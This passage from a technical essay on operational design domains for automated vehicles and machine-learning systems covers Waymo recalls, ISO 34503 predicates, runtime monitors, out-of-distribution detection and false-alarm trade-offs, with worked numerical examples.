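The Board blamed "specification and design errors in the software". It recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the accident as a case study in system engineering. This seems to describe the overflow better, since the conversion was safe on one rocket and unsafe on the other. The Board's description fits the shutdown rule, which would have been dangerous on any rocket whose two units shared a software fault.

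### Authority depends on a decision

An engineer with the planned trajectory could have calculated that Ariane 5 would exceed the software's limits, but no measurement of a road can show that a permit has ended. The freeway lanes looked no different when California barred Waymo's robotaxis from them on 11 November 2026, a ban reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

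Some decisions leave physical signs, such as cones, a "road closed" board or a police officer's raised hand. A camera can detect these, but they are only evidence of a decision. The wind can blow the board over while the closure is still in force, or workers can leave cones behind after the road reopens. A clock can show that a permit has reached its expiry date, but not that the regulator withdrew it early. Better sensors can't detect a withdrawal that nobody has signalled to the vehicle or its operator.

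Even when someone signals a decision, the vehicle has to interpret the signal correctly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told the US road safety regulator that its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and that in May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area had driven between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If a car's specification requires it to obey such signals, missing one is a failure of correctness as well as a breach of authority.

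The remedies also differ. A company can widen its shuttle's domain by showing that the shuttle drives well in rain, but only the regulator can grant a permit, however good the evidence.

### Can a good average settle the matter?

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, consider a *positive risk balance* necessary for acceptable safety but not sufficient. A company's cars have a positive risk balance if they kill and injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A company with this result might accept the distinctions above but doubt that they matter, arguing that its cars are safe enough wherever they go.

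Some of Koopman and Widen's reasons concern measurement. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, so a fair comparison has to look at people and computers driving in similar conditions. Deaths are also rare, at about one per 74 million miles in the US, and when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming only one to three million miles each. Larger fleets have since reduced the problem of too few miles. If 4,488 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 74 million miles in about five and a half months, although a reliable estimate of the death rate would take several times as long.

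Their other reasons would apply even if the average were measured perfectly. Total deaths could fall by half while all the remaining victims were children getting on or off school buses. Or cars could save 1,000 occupants and kill 100 more pedestrians, an example they take from the researcher Noah Goodall. They think many people would reject such a transfer of risk. Courts also judge particular acts, so a driver with a perfect 40-year record is still guilty after running a red light while drunk. US regulators tend to order or negotiate recalls over specific dangerous behaviours, such as rolling through stop signs, rather than over a vehicle's total crash rate.

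The best reply is that the average crash rate already includes departures from the domain. If robotaxis strayed into construction zones during the measured miles, the total includes any resulting crashes. A low total therefore shows that the departures did little harm, and a separate penalty for them would count the same risk twice.

This is right about harm that has already occurred, but a departure often causes none. A Waymo spokesperson stressed to Newsweek that the incidents near a Highway 101 construction site had involved no collisions or injuries, according to Paoletto. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. Each time a car does this without hitting anyone, it adds crash-free miles and very slightly lowers the average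 crash rate.

Suppose, using an invented number, that each entry into an active construction zone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a worker. The recall report describes at least 13 entries in April and May. Thirteen entries would account for 0.013 expected deaths, and there would be almost a 99% chance that the crash record showed no deaths at all. This would add little to total harm, since human drivers cause 0.013 deaths in about a million miles, which a fleet of this size might cover in two or three days. But road workers would bear all of this risk, and the total would not reveal that.

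An average also predicts future departures poorly if their frequency changes, as in the earlier example of the car that met more work zones. Departures are not always independent, either. All seven Bay Area cars entered the construction lanes on the same day, and an error in shared software could affect many cars at once.

Koopman and Widen support their claims about the law better than their claims about public opinion. They admit that their most striking hypotheticals are too specific to be likely, and much of what they say about public acceptance is prediction. They cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate driverless cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance might require a hundredfold improvement. The study is evidence of how safe the cars have to be on average, but it doesn't show that people want other constraints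 as well.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen define a system as acceptable if its safety case shows that it meets every *safety constraint*. A limit on net risk is one possible constraint. They deliberately leave the operating environment out of their definition of a safety case, because a driverless car has to respond acceptably even outside its domain.

### A failure inside the domain, or a departure from it?

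A failure counts against a system's reliability figure only if it happens inside the operating domain. If it happens outside, engineers have to explain how the system got there. A developer who wants to protect the figure therefore has a motive to classify failures as having happened outside the domain.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported this as a defect, which suggests a failure inside the domain. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the "approved scope of operation" the same day to exclude more conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. If another car drove into a flood in those conditions the next day, the same behaviour would count as a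 departure from the domain.

ISO 21448, a standard for road-vehicle hazards that can arise without a malfunction, adds two labels. The flood case might involve an *insufficiency of specification*, if nobody had specified that the car must stop for deep water, or a *performance insufficiency*, if the car could not judge the depth. The recall report leaves the cause field blank.

The construction-zone recall is even harder to classify. NHTSA's report attributes the cars' behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Driving into a recognised zone is a decision error, but a car that fails to recognise the zone can't detect that it has left its domain, if construction zones are outside it. Waymo addressed both possibilities with software to improve recognition and change the priorities, and it changed its operations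 to keep cars away from planned construction.

One sensible rule is to judge each failure against the domain as it was written before the failure. This would stop a developer from redrawing the boundary to exclude an embarrassing case. By that rule, the April flood was probably inside the domain, since Waymo had to add exclusions afterwards. A failure can be both a departure from the domain and an error if the specification required the system to detect the boundary and stop.

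The rule works only if someone can tell whether a condition held without looking at how the system performed. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes an automatic braking system for pedestrian crossings and lists, as one of its domain assumptions, that the system can perceive the crossing. If the system missed a crossing in plain view, a developer could argue that the assumption was false, so the software met its specification. If the assumption were instead that the markings are free of snow and nothing blocks the view from 30 metres away, an inspector could check it at the roadside, and missing a crossing in those conditions would count as a failure inside the domain.

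## How is an operating domain written so that it can be checked?

A written operational design domain (ODD) is useful for checking only if people who see the same road, weather and traffic would agree on whether those conditions fall inside it. An inspector can stand 30 metres from a crossing and confirm that nothing blocks the view, but has no comparable way to confirm that a road is "suitable for automated driving". A runtime monitor needs an even stricter definition, because it can only compare data with limits that somebody has set.

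### From a definition to a list of attributes

The ODD definition introduced earlier comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021). The definition leaves its list of conditions open and doesn't explain how to write a limit.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, supplies a vocabulary and rules for using it. It sorts conditions into three groups:

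| Group | What it covers | Examples for the hospital shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed position, such as roads, junctions and signs | The surveyed route and its crossings |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity | Daylight, light rain, a phone signal |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic and the vehicle itself | Cyclists, and the shuttle's own speed |

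The groups don't correspond to how quickly things change. A movable bridge counts as scenery because it stays in one place, even while it is open to let a ship through. An engineer who surveyed the scenery only once would miss some conditions that change within minutes.

The rules also determine how to read omissions. If an ODD lists "rain" without further detail, it includes every intensity of rain, so the developer of a vehicle that can handle only light rain (below 2.5 mm per hour) has to state that limit. If the ODD names a zone, everything in the zone is included unless the developer excludes it. For example, if the shuttle's ODD named a zone around the hospital and didn't mention roadworks, the developer could not later argue that a crash in roadworks there had happened outside the domain.

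The 2023 edition of ISO 34503 is still current, and BSI (2025) has rewritten its earlier taxonomy, PAS 1883, as a guide to applying the ISO standard. J3016 is likely to change sooner. ISO lists the joint international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision, and DIN, the German standards body, lists the replacement, which has the same title, as a committee draft.

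Software also needs a file format for the ODD. ASAM (2025), an association that writes data standards for vehicle development, released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD standard in April 2025. Developers can use it to store an ODD as structured text or a spreadsheet and convert between the two. An earlier ASAM concept paper required the format to be "measurable and verifiable", but a file can still contain a limit on a quantity that nobody can measure. The standard has not settled the vocabulary either. At ASAM's 2026 technical seminar, a Volkswagen engineer said that the industry is not always clear about what "ODD", "taxonomy", "service area" and "scenario" mean (Iggulden, 2026).

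### Designed, target and current domains

ISO distinguishes the ODD from two other sets of conditions. The *target operational domain* is the set of conditions in which the system will be deployed, which for the shuttle means conditions on the hospital route throughout the year. The *current operational domain* is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

The developer can compare the target domain with the ODD before the shuttle carries passengers. If the ODD allows only light rain but heavier rain falls on the route on 40 days a year, the operator knows in advance that the shuttle will have to stop or hand over to someone on about 40 days a year. The vehicle or a dispatcher must also compare the current domain with the ODD throughout every trip. If rain is falling at 4 mm per hour, for example, the shuttle would be within its target domain but outside its ODD.

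ISO 34503 is inconsistent about whether the target domain or the ODD should be larger. It says that the target domain is often larger, but later says that one can generally expect the ODD to cover the whole target domain. The later statement is better read as an aim, since the standard also says that no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur in a deployment. The standard therefore calls for a fallback manoeuvre whenever the vehicle leaves its ODD.

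A perfect match between the ODD and the target domain would not have revealed the problem with the re-laid hospital road, because both described the old crossing when the developer compared them in March. Only a comparison with the current road could show that both descriptions were out of date.

### Four conditions as predicates

A *predicate* is a statement that is true or false once its variables have values. "Light rain" becomes a predicate when someone replaces it with "the rain rate is below 2.5 mm per hour". Predicates can also combine several conditions. In an example from ISO, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain, so the predicate is

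(no rain and speed ≤ 70) or (rain and speed ≤ 40).

A vehicle driving at 60 km/h leaves its domain when rain begins, and can return to it by slowing down.

ISO 34503 leaves monitoring requirements out of its scope, so the developer has to decide where each value comes from and how far to trust it. Part of the shuttle's domain might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Predicate | Data source | Possible error | Oldest data accepted |
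|---|---|---|---|
| Rain rate is below 2.5 mm per hour | Rain gauge on the hospital roof | 0.3 mm per hour either way | 5 minutes |
| Visibility is above 200 metres | Optical sensor beside the route | 10% either way | 1 minute |
| Posted speed limit is at most 30 km/h | Map, checked by a camera that reads signs | A wholly wrong value, such as 30 for 80 | 1 day for the map |
| The shuttle has the newest map, based on a survey of the present road | Operator's map server and survey records | Changes that the surveyor missed or that came later | 30 days for the survey |

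For rain, the developer can convert error and age into a safety margin. Suppose the gauge showed a rate of m, its error is at most e, the reading is a minutes old, and the rain can intensify by at most r each minute. The rate now could be as high as m + e + ra. The shuttle can be sure that it is below the limit L only if

m + e + ra < L.

If r is 0.2 mm per hour per minute, a reading that is five minutes old must be below 2.5 − 0.3 − 1.0 = 1.2 mm per hour, less than half the written limit. A reading one minute old could be as high as 2.0. After 11 minutes, even a reading of zero would not show that the rain is still within the limit. Rain can intensify far faster than this in a sudden shower, so the roof gauge might be useful only in steady weather. Fresher data may not be available, because some gauges count rain in steps of 0.2 mm, and each step takes almost five minutes to collect at 2.5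 mm per hour.

For visibility, the margin raises the required reading instead of lowering it. If fog can reduce visibility by 50 metres in a minute, a one-minute-old reading has to be above about 278 metres, because 90% of 278 is 250.

Such a margin doesn't work for the speed limit, because a camera that misreads a sign can be far off, for example by mistaking an 80 for a 30. It is more useful to compare two independent sources for the limit and treat a disagreement as a reason to stop. However, a temporary limit might appear in neither source if its sign is missing.

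The map predicate has two parts, and software can check only the first exactly. The shuttle can compare its map's version number with the newest one on the server, but after the roadworks the March map would still be the newest until somebody surveyed the road again. If the council changes the road about once a year, at random times, and a surveyor visits every 30 days, the chance that the road has changed since the last survey averages 4% and reaches about 8% just before the next visit.

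Translating a written domain into a working monitor can introduce further errors. Torens, Gupta and colleagues did this in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* for a drone that looks for people on a landing pad. Its ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll angles of up to 10 degrees either way. Their program converted each limit into a trigger that reports a violation. Someone had to match each term in the ODD to a column in the drone's log files by hand, and the log recorded altitude in millimetres above sea level, while the ODD used metres.

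Torens and colleagues print altitude triggers of 200 and 230, which would be right for ground about 180 metres above sea level. A drone flying there at a permitted 30 metres above the ground would log an altitude of 210,000 millimetres. If the monitor compared that number with the triggers without converting it to metres, it would report a violation for the whole flight. They suggest that a monitor could instead treat the first altitude in the log as zero. This avoids looking up the height of the ground, but it gives the wrong answer if the log begins with the drone already in the air.

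### Conditions that resist measurement

Some conditions that are easy to write into an ODD can be hard for sensors to detect. Torens and colleagues give the examples of cloudiness, "urban environment", and the difference between cobblestones and concrete. One solution they take from earlier work on ODD languages is to define such a term by a rule over quantities that sensors can measure. Light rain, for example, can be defined by droplet size and rain rate. They conclude that if no sensor can determine a condition, or the sensor has failed, the system cannot safely use the machine-learning component that depends on that condition.

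A condition such as "ordinary pedestrian behaviour" is harder to check, although any safety case for the shuttle presumably assumes something like it. A developer could replace it with limits that a computer can check, such as at most 20 people within 30 metres and nobody moving faster than 3 metres per second. But the shuttle would have to count the people with the same cameras and software that it uses to avoid them. If it failed to detect half of a crowd, the count would be too low, and the condition could be satisfied when it should not be. A separate camera mounted on a lamp post would avoid this problem in the places it covers.

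"Ordinary" is also partly a claim about frequency. A child occasionally runs into the road on any street, so one such event doesn't show that the street has become unusual. Ten in an hour might, perhaps because a school has moved its gate. No predicate about a single moment can express this, so someone has to count events over days or weeks, as with the work zones in the road-repair example.

### Choosing what to write down

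Listing more attributes doesn't necessarily improve the description of an operating domain. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins consider an analyst who tries to record every object that might appear in an office, along with its size, colour, texture and opacity. The list would never end, and most of the details on it would have no effect on safety. It could also lead engineers to build abilities the system doesn't need, such as telling chairs from cabinets when it only has to avoid both.

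One proposal is to define a *context of safe operation*, which consists of a model of the domain, the scenarios the system will go through, and the things it can do autonomously. Engineers define these together, because a change to one can alter what matters in the others. They start with a rough version of each, then repeatedly make some design decisions, update the context, analyse what could go wrong, and write safety requirements and restrictions on the domain. They add detail only when the analysis shows it is needed.

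Osborne and Hawkins defined an operating domain for a robot that carries small packages around a university building. Their first domain model contained little more than rooms, corridors, a lift, and stairs and toilets that the robot must not enter. A hazard analysis then suggested that some objects might be hard for the available sensors to detect. After choosing sensors, the team added three such objects to the model: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors, and a transparent container. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three under all lighting conditions. The team therefore specified which sensors the robot must have working in the dark, and listed the combinations of lighting and equipment faults that would take it outside its domain.

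With this method, a domain can depend on the state of the machine. In one of the paper's examples, the robot can tolerate light of 11 lux or less while its infrared camera works, but may be effectively blind if the camera also fails. Between normal and unsafe operation, the paper defines a reduced domain in which the system may continue with restrictions, such as a lower speed. The paper also warns about values that hover around a limit. If clouds keep moving the light level across 11 lux, the robot would repeatedly slow down and speed up. Setting a higher threshold for speeding up than for slowing down prevents this. For example, the robot could slow down at 11 lux and speed up again only above 15 lux (the 15 is invented).

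The method also changes what engineers monitor. Rain matters to a vehicle mainly because it obscures sensors and makes the road slippery. Osborne and Hawkins therefore recommend monitoring the sensors and the friction directly, and say that reliable technology exists for both. On the shuttle, these measurements would also detect mud on a lens or wet leaves on a dry day, which the rain predicate would miss. But a friction measurement usually describes the road under the wheels, not the road ahead. ISO asks for enough warning of an approaching boundary for the vehicle to respond in time. A weather forecast might provide that even if it is less precise, so the shuttle would probably need both the forecast and the direct measurements.

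Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge that they have demonstrated the method on only one system, and that nobody has yet integrated it with ordinary safety engineering. The method also relies on the analysts to notice what matters. For example, they included the transparent container in the model because they suspected it would be difficult.

### Linking the domain to the argument

In the five-node argument for the shuttle, the route specification appeared beside the main claim but was not linked to particular pieces of evidence. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) try to supply such links in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They use an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that specifies how terms relate. Software can search it and check it for contradictions.

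Their example is a car that parks itself and uses a neural network to detect obstacles. They first list the abilities the car needs and the conditions each depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on weather, sun angle and lighting. They then work back from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, to the events that could cause it and the measurable conditions behind those events. Finally, they divide each condition into numerical bands. Light rain is below 0.25 cm per hour, which matches the ISO limit, and the worst category of fog is visibility below 60 metres.

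The ontology connects these conditions to hazards, hazards to goals in the safety case, and goals to evidence. Each item of evidence in the study also has a confidence model called a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with a table for each one that gives the probability of its values, depending on the variables that feed into it. When the car detects rain, the software enters "rain" as an observation and recalculates how much confidence to place in the training data, the trained network's robustness and its tests under these conditions. In principle, an engineer could ask which claims fog weakens and get an answer immediately.

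The confidence scores can be no more accurate than the tables, which experts fill in first and can later revise using data. One input is meant to measure how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, but its formula divides the number of times relevant scenarios appear by the number of samples, so a data set containing only one relevant scene, repeated a thousand times, would get a perfect score. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the system in a driving simulator while changing the weather, and showed that it produced scores as the car drove. They don't report whether low scores coincided with missed obstacles, which an operator would need to know before relying on the scores.

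They also let software redraw the boundaries of the domain. A *decision tree*, a program that learns a series of yes-or-no tests from examples, examines records of simulated drives and finds the limits that separate safe ones from unsafe ones. Somebody should review the result, because two of the printed rules conflict. For the same lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. At 60 km/h in light rain, the car would be both inside and outside its domain. This may be only a printing error, but a monitor would need consistent rules.

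### Ryan and McDermid's objection

All these methods describe the domain in human terms. Ryan and McDermid object that these terms need not match the inputs that a neural network handles well. They argue that human terms made sense for older systems because engineers could design a component to work over a known range, such as a range of temperatures, and a simple sensor could detect when conditions left that range. Those systems also had a human operator who understood the environment in much the same way as the designers. Neither reason applies to a neural network driving by itself. A monitor that checks the written ODD can miss conditions in which the network fails, such as the December sun in the earlier example. It might also raise needless alarms, since fog that impairs a human driver may not impair the network.

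The objection is strongest for perception and much weaker for the map version, because an outdated map is a problem whatever the network can detect. Developers can also narrow the gap by basing the written limits on the training data. Torens and colleagues chose their drone's altitude range because they had recorded the training images at those heights, and people would look too small from higher up. They noted that time of day and image brightness also belonged in the ODD, but left both out of their demonstration. This approach works only for differences that somebody has thought to record.

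Ryan and McDermid propose interrogating the trained network, but they would still use the human description of the operating domain to design the system. Engineers would retrain the network only if a gap between the described and actual domains was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it, partly because retraining can move the boundaries. A safety case that relied on an interrogation done before retraining might therefore not apply to the retrained network.

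The researchers weren't sure the proposal was feasible. One difficulty is that engineers have to describe a gap in real-world terms to analyse it, but a network's weaknesses may not correspond to anything with a name. Engineers would also have to decide how long the network can safely stay outside its actual domain, since a single misread frame may be harmless.

Some later work addresses parts of the problem. The decision trees of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance are a modest form of interrogation, because they derive limits from how the system behaved rather than from what its designers expected. They can find boundaries only in the variables they receive, such as rain, fog and speed, so they would not capture the effect of street art that looks like a bus. *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features* (2024) also aims for specifications that people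 can interpret and monitors can check.

Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes formal links between each data set and the ODD so that developers can check that one stays within the other. For the shuttle, developers could use such links to find that the ODD includes rain but the training images don't. They would not find the problem with the December sun unless someone had divided "daylight" by season or by the sun's height.

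## How does a running system detect that it has left its domain?

A system with a well-written operating domain still has to notice when its surroundings no longer match that domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to show why this is difficult. A car built for Europe may meet a Chinese sign, which is outside its operational design domain (ODD). It may also meet a European sign so rare that hardly any training images included it, or a sign that was in the training images but that the neural network failed to learn.

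Checking the car's location would prevent the problem with the Chinese sign. A program that compares new images with the training images might detect the rare sign. Neither would help with the sign that the network failed to learn, because that sign is inside the domain and looks like the training data. Engineers have therefore developed several kinds of runtime monitor for different problems.

### Rule checks on measured attributes

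The simplest monitors compare measurements with written limits. The previous section described one that a group at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) wrote for a drone that stood in for a future air taxi and used a neural network to look for people on a landing pad. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports how the monitor performed with data from real flights.

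The drone could fly at up to 100 metres, twice the maximum height in the network's ODD. The ODD also required the drone to stay inside a *geofence*, a virtual boundary around an area. The monitor took speed, angle and position from the drone's sensors. It calculated height above the ground by subtracting the ground level on a terrain map from the drone's altitude. A second monitor checked the quality of the images, and a "safety switch" treated the network's output as trustworthy only if both checks passed.

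In October 2022 the team flew the drone 12 times at an airfield, mostly over mannequins. Some flights broke the limits on purpose, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The team then labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand:

| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of the network's detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
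| Recall (share of the mannequins that it found) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The written limits clearly separated conditions in which the network worked well from those in which it didn't. The size of the improvement depends on how many bad flights the team chose to include. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. The drone could hover and look again, since the network processed up to 15 images per second, but a network that misses someone in one image may well miss them in the next. The team had not connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights did not show whether an aircraft would respond to a violation in time.

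*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The network's ODD required clear daylight and no fog, but the data set contained no weather records, so the rule monitor checked only whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range for a normal approach.

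The network made errors on 20% of their 2,212 test images. The monitor rejected about a fifth of the images, and by their figures the network had made errors on 22% of those, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught almost as many errors. DLR's limits may have worked better because its drone flew far outside them, whereas the runway network may have performed well just outside the normal approach. As Ryan and McDermid warned, a monitor can check a written limit perfectly and still poorly predict where a network fails.

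### Inputs unlike the training data

An *out-of-distribution detector* compares each new input with the data used to train the network. DLR's detector calculated four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (which is low when contrast is low) and the share of pixels on edges. The team calculated these for every training image, fitted a curve to each property's values, and chose cut-offs beyond which there were too few training images to trust the network. In flight, the detector could reject an image if any property was past its cut-off. It could also combine all four into a single distance from the training data, which takes into account that some properties tend to rise and fall together.

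For the last flight, Torens and colleagues imitated a faulty camera by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value never rose above 0.01 with the tape on and never fell below 0.1 without it. A detector that used the edge value could easily recognise this kind of blur, but one that used only the other three measures would probably have missed it.

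Using more measures also causes more false alarms. If each of four cut-offs excludes 1% of ordinary images, and the properties are independent, the detector will reject 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, when nothing has changed. Dario and colleagues used the same four properties, and their detector rejected 19% of the ordinary test images, which showed runways that were not in the training data. They then corrupted the images artificially, with results that varied widely:

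| Corruption | Images on which the network erred | Share of those images rejected | Share of the other images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild random noise | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |

The detector flagged noise and fog as unusual, but the network could still find the runway in most of those images. With frosted blur, the detector rejected a smaller share of the images that caused errors than of those that didn't.

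Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks the network's internal values for signs of a mistake. Among the ordinary test images it rejected, the network had made an error on 38%, so this monitor was considerably more selective than the other two. Running all three monitors in sequence caught 48% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly. The researchers conclude that this leaves the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

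### Confidence in each design assumption

A third family of monitors estimates whether each assumption in the system's safety argument still holds. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, describes an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the sea floor. Engineers use a model of the vehicle to prove mathematically that it will neither lose the pipeline nor hit an obstacle. The proof can fail in practice if a strong current changes how the vehicle responds to commands, or if particles in the water degrade its sonar images.

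Some of the proof's assumptions always matter. The vehicle must be in a position that the proof covers, move as the model predicts, and measure its distance and angle to the pipeline accurately enough. Which other assumptions matter depends on whether the vehicle reports an obstacle. If it does, the obstacle must be real and the measured distance to it about right. If it doesn't, it must not have missed one. (The formula in the paper swaps the conditions about false and missed obstacles, apparently by mistake.) Checking only the assumptions that matter at the moment avoids needless alarms.

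The vehicle cannot observe its true distance from an obstacle, so a monitor can only estimate the probability that an assumption holds. These estimates are combined into one confidence figure. If the assumptions are enough to guarantee safety, the probability that they all hold is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe. The confidence figure estimates P(H) from the first section, the probability that the preconditions hold, and the vehicle keeps updating it as it moves.

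Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, tested the idea on a simulated vehicle with two assumptions. One was that its distance and angle to the pipeline were within the range the proof covered. The other was that it moved as the model predicted. Each run had a 33% chance of a stuck fin, which would break the second assumption. In 194 runs, they used the monitors to predict whether the vehicle would stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. When the assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed within those distances only 6% of the time.

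They scored each method roughly by how often it would give a higher confidence to a safe moment than to an unsafe one, so that guessing would score 0.5:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Position monitor alone | 0.80 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.66 |
| The two confidences multiplied together | 0.82 |
| A statistical model trained on both monitors' results together | 0.92 |

Multiplication improved only slightly on the position monitor, while learning how the monitors' results varied together helped much more.

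Multiplying the probabilities also becomes less informative as the number of assumptions grows. If ten assumptions each have a 95% chance of holding and are independent, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. If they aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. If murky water tends to break several assumptions at once, the true figure will usually be above 60%, and the vehicle will raise unnecessary alarms.

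A confidence figure should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the moments given 80% confidence turn out to be safe. In the band of confidence levels where it did worst, the multiplied figure was too high by about 18 percentage points. Ruchkin and colleagues then adjusted the monitors to penalise overconfidence. On average, the figure was no longer too high in any band, but its typical error grew from 11 to 31 points because it was now far too pessimistic. In their other test, a simulated car climbing a hill, the same adjustment hardly reduced the overconfidence. They suggest using such figures as an early warning rather than as the final judgement on safety.

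### Onboard and control-centre monitoring

The *dependability cage* combines onboard monitoring with a person in a control centre. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues developed a version for a parcel van that drives itself between delivery points while a postman walks part of the route (*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, 2023).

The original design had one monitor for safety rules and another to check whether the current situation resembled those engineers had tested. The team built only the first. It used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to detect obstacles within a zone around the van that grew with speed and changed shape when the van turned. A separate program measured the sharpness of the camera images. If either check failed, the van made an emergency stop, and only a human could release it.

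In the planned delivery scenario, the van makes an emergency stop for three reasons, and the remote driver in the control centre responds differently to each. When the road narrows, the driver switches the van to a restricted mode with a lower speed and a smaller safety zone so it can get through. When children run into the road, the driver waits for them to leave. When leaves cover the camera, the driver asks the postman to remove them. The onboard monitor can detect an obstacle or a blocked camera, but it can't determine what to do next.

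Aniculaesei and colleagues tried the system on a model car and then on a full-size vehicle on a test track. They adjusted it until the vehicle stopped at least a metre before a stationary obstacle from speeds of about 5 to 20 km/h. They also had to filter out stray lidar points that would have caused unnecessary stops. They did not run the whole scenario on the track or measure how often the monitor missed something. Because they never built the monitor for unfamiliar situations, the vehicle could enter untested conditions undetected as long as the road was clear and the camera images were sharp.

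The control centre also needs a working connection. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) notes that gaps in network coverage can break the domain for remote driving into separate "islands". Vehicles may stop when they lose the connection, as robotaxis reportedly did when a concert overloaded the phone network. A vehicle therefore needs a response that works without outside help.

### Why most alarms can be false

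Domain exits are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a car drives 100,000 road segments, of which 100 are outside its domain. Its monitor detects 95% of these, but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the segments inside the domain. The table shows what happens with this monitor and with one that raises a tenth as many false alarms (all the numbers are invented):

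| | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain segments detected | 95 | 95 |
| Out-of-domain segments missed | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 9% | about 49% |
| Average distance between alarms, with 100-metre segments | 9 km | 51 km |

If π is the share of segments outside the domain, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

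πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

For 90% of its alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm on at most about one in 9,500 segments inside the domain.

A car that doesn't detect that it has left its domain keeps driving in conditions that its safety evidence doesn't cover. This is often harmless, but it can kill someone. A false alarm usually causes only a delay, but it can be dangerous. Torens and colleagues point out that an air taxi that doesn't land because of a false alarm is safe while it can hover or fly to another pad, but may not be once it has no alternatives left.

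Making a monitor less sensitive usually reduces false alarms, but it also makes the monitor miss more exits. Suppose that cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% also cut the share of exits it detects from 95% to 80%. The monitor would raise about 900 fewer false alarms and miss 15 more exits, so the change would be worthwhile only if a missed exit was less than 60 times as bad as a false alarm.

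A second monitor could help. If the car has two independent monitors with the original error rates and responds only when both raise an alarm, false alarms fall from 999 to about 10, while missed exits rise from 5 to about 10. About 90% of the alarms it responds to would be real. But two cameras facing the same low sun are not independent and would often be wrong at the same time.

The car could also use what the operator already knows about a route. On a route with planned roadworks, perhaps one segment in ten is outside the domain, and about 91% of the original monitor's alarms would be real. The car could therefore treat an alarm there as probably true, and look for confirmation on other routes if it has time.

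### Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, a vehicle can continue with restrictions, hand control to a person or go to a safe state. The time each response takes determines how early the monitor has to detect the boundary. The hospital shuttle in the earlier example travels at 25 km/h, and its brakes can stop it within 12 metres. If its monitor takes two seconds to detect a problem, the shuttle travels 14 metres before it responds.

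| Response | Time after detection | Total distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 10 km/h | 2 seconds | 24 metres |
| Stop | 3.5 seconds | 26 metres |
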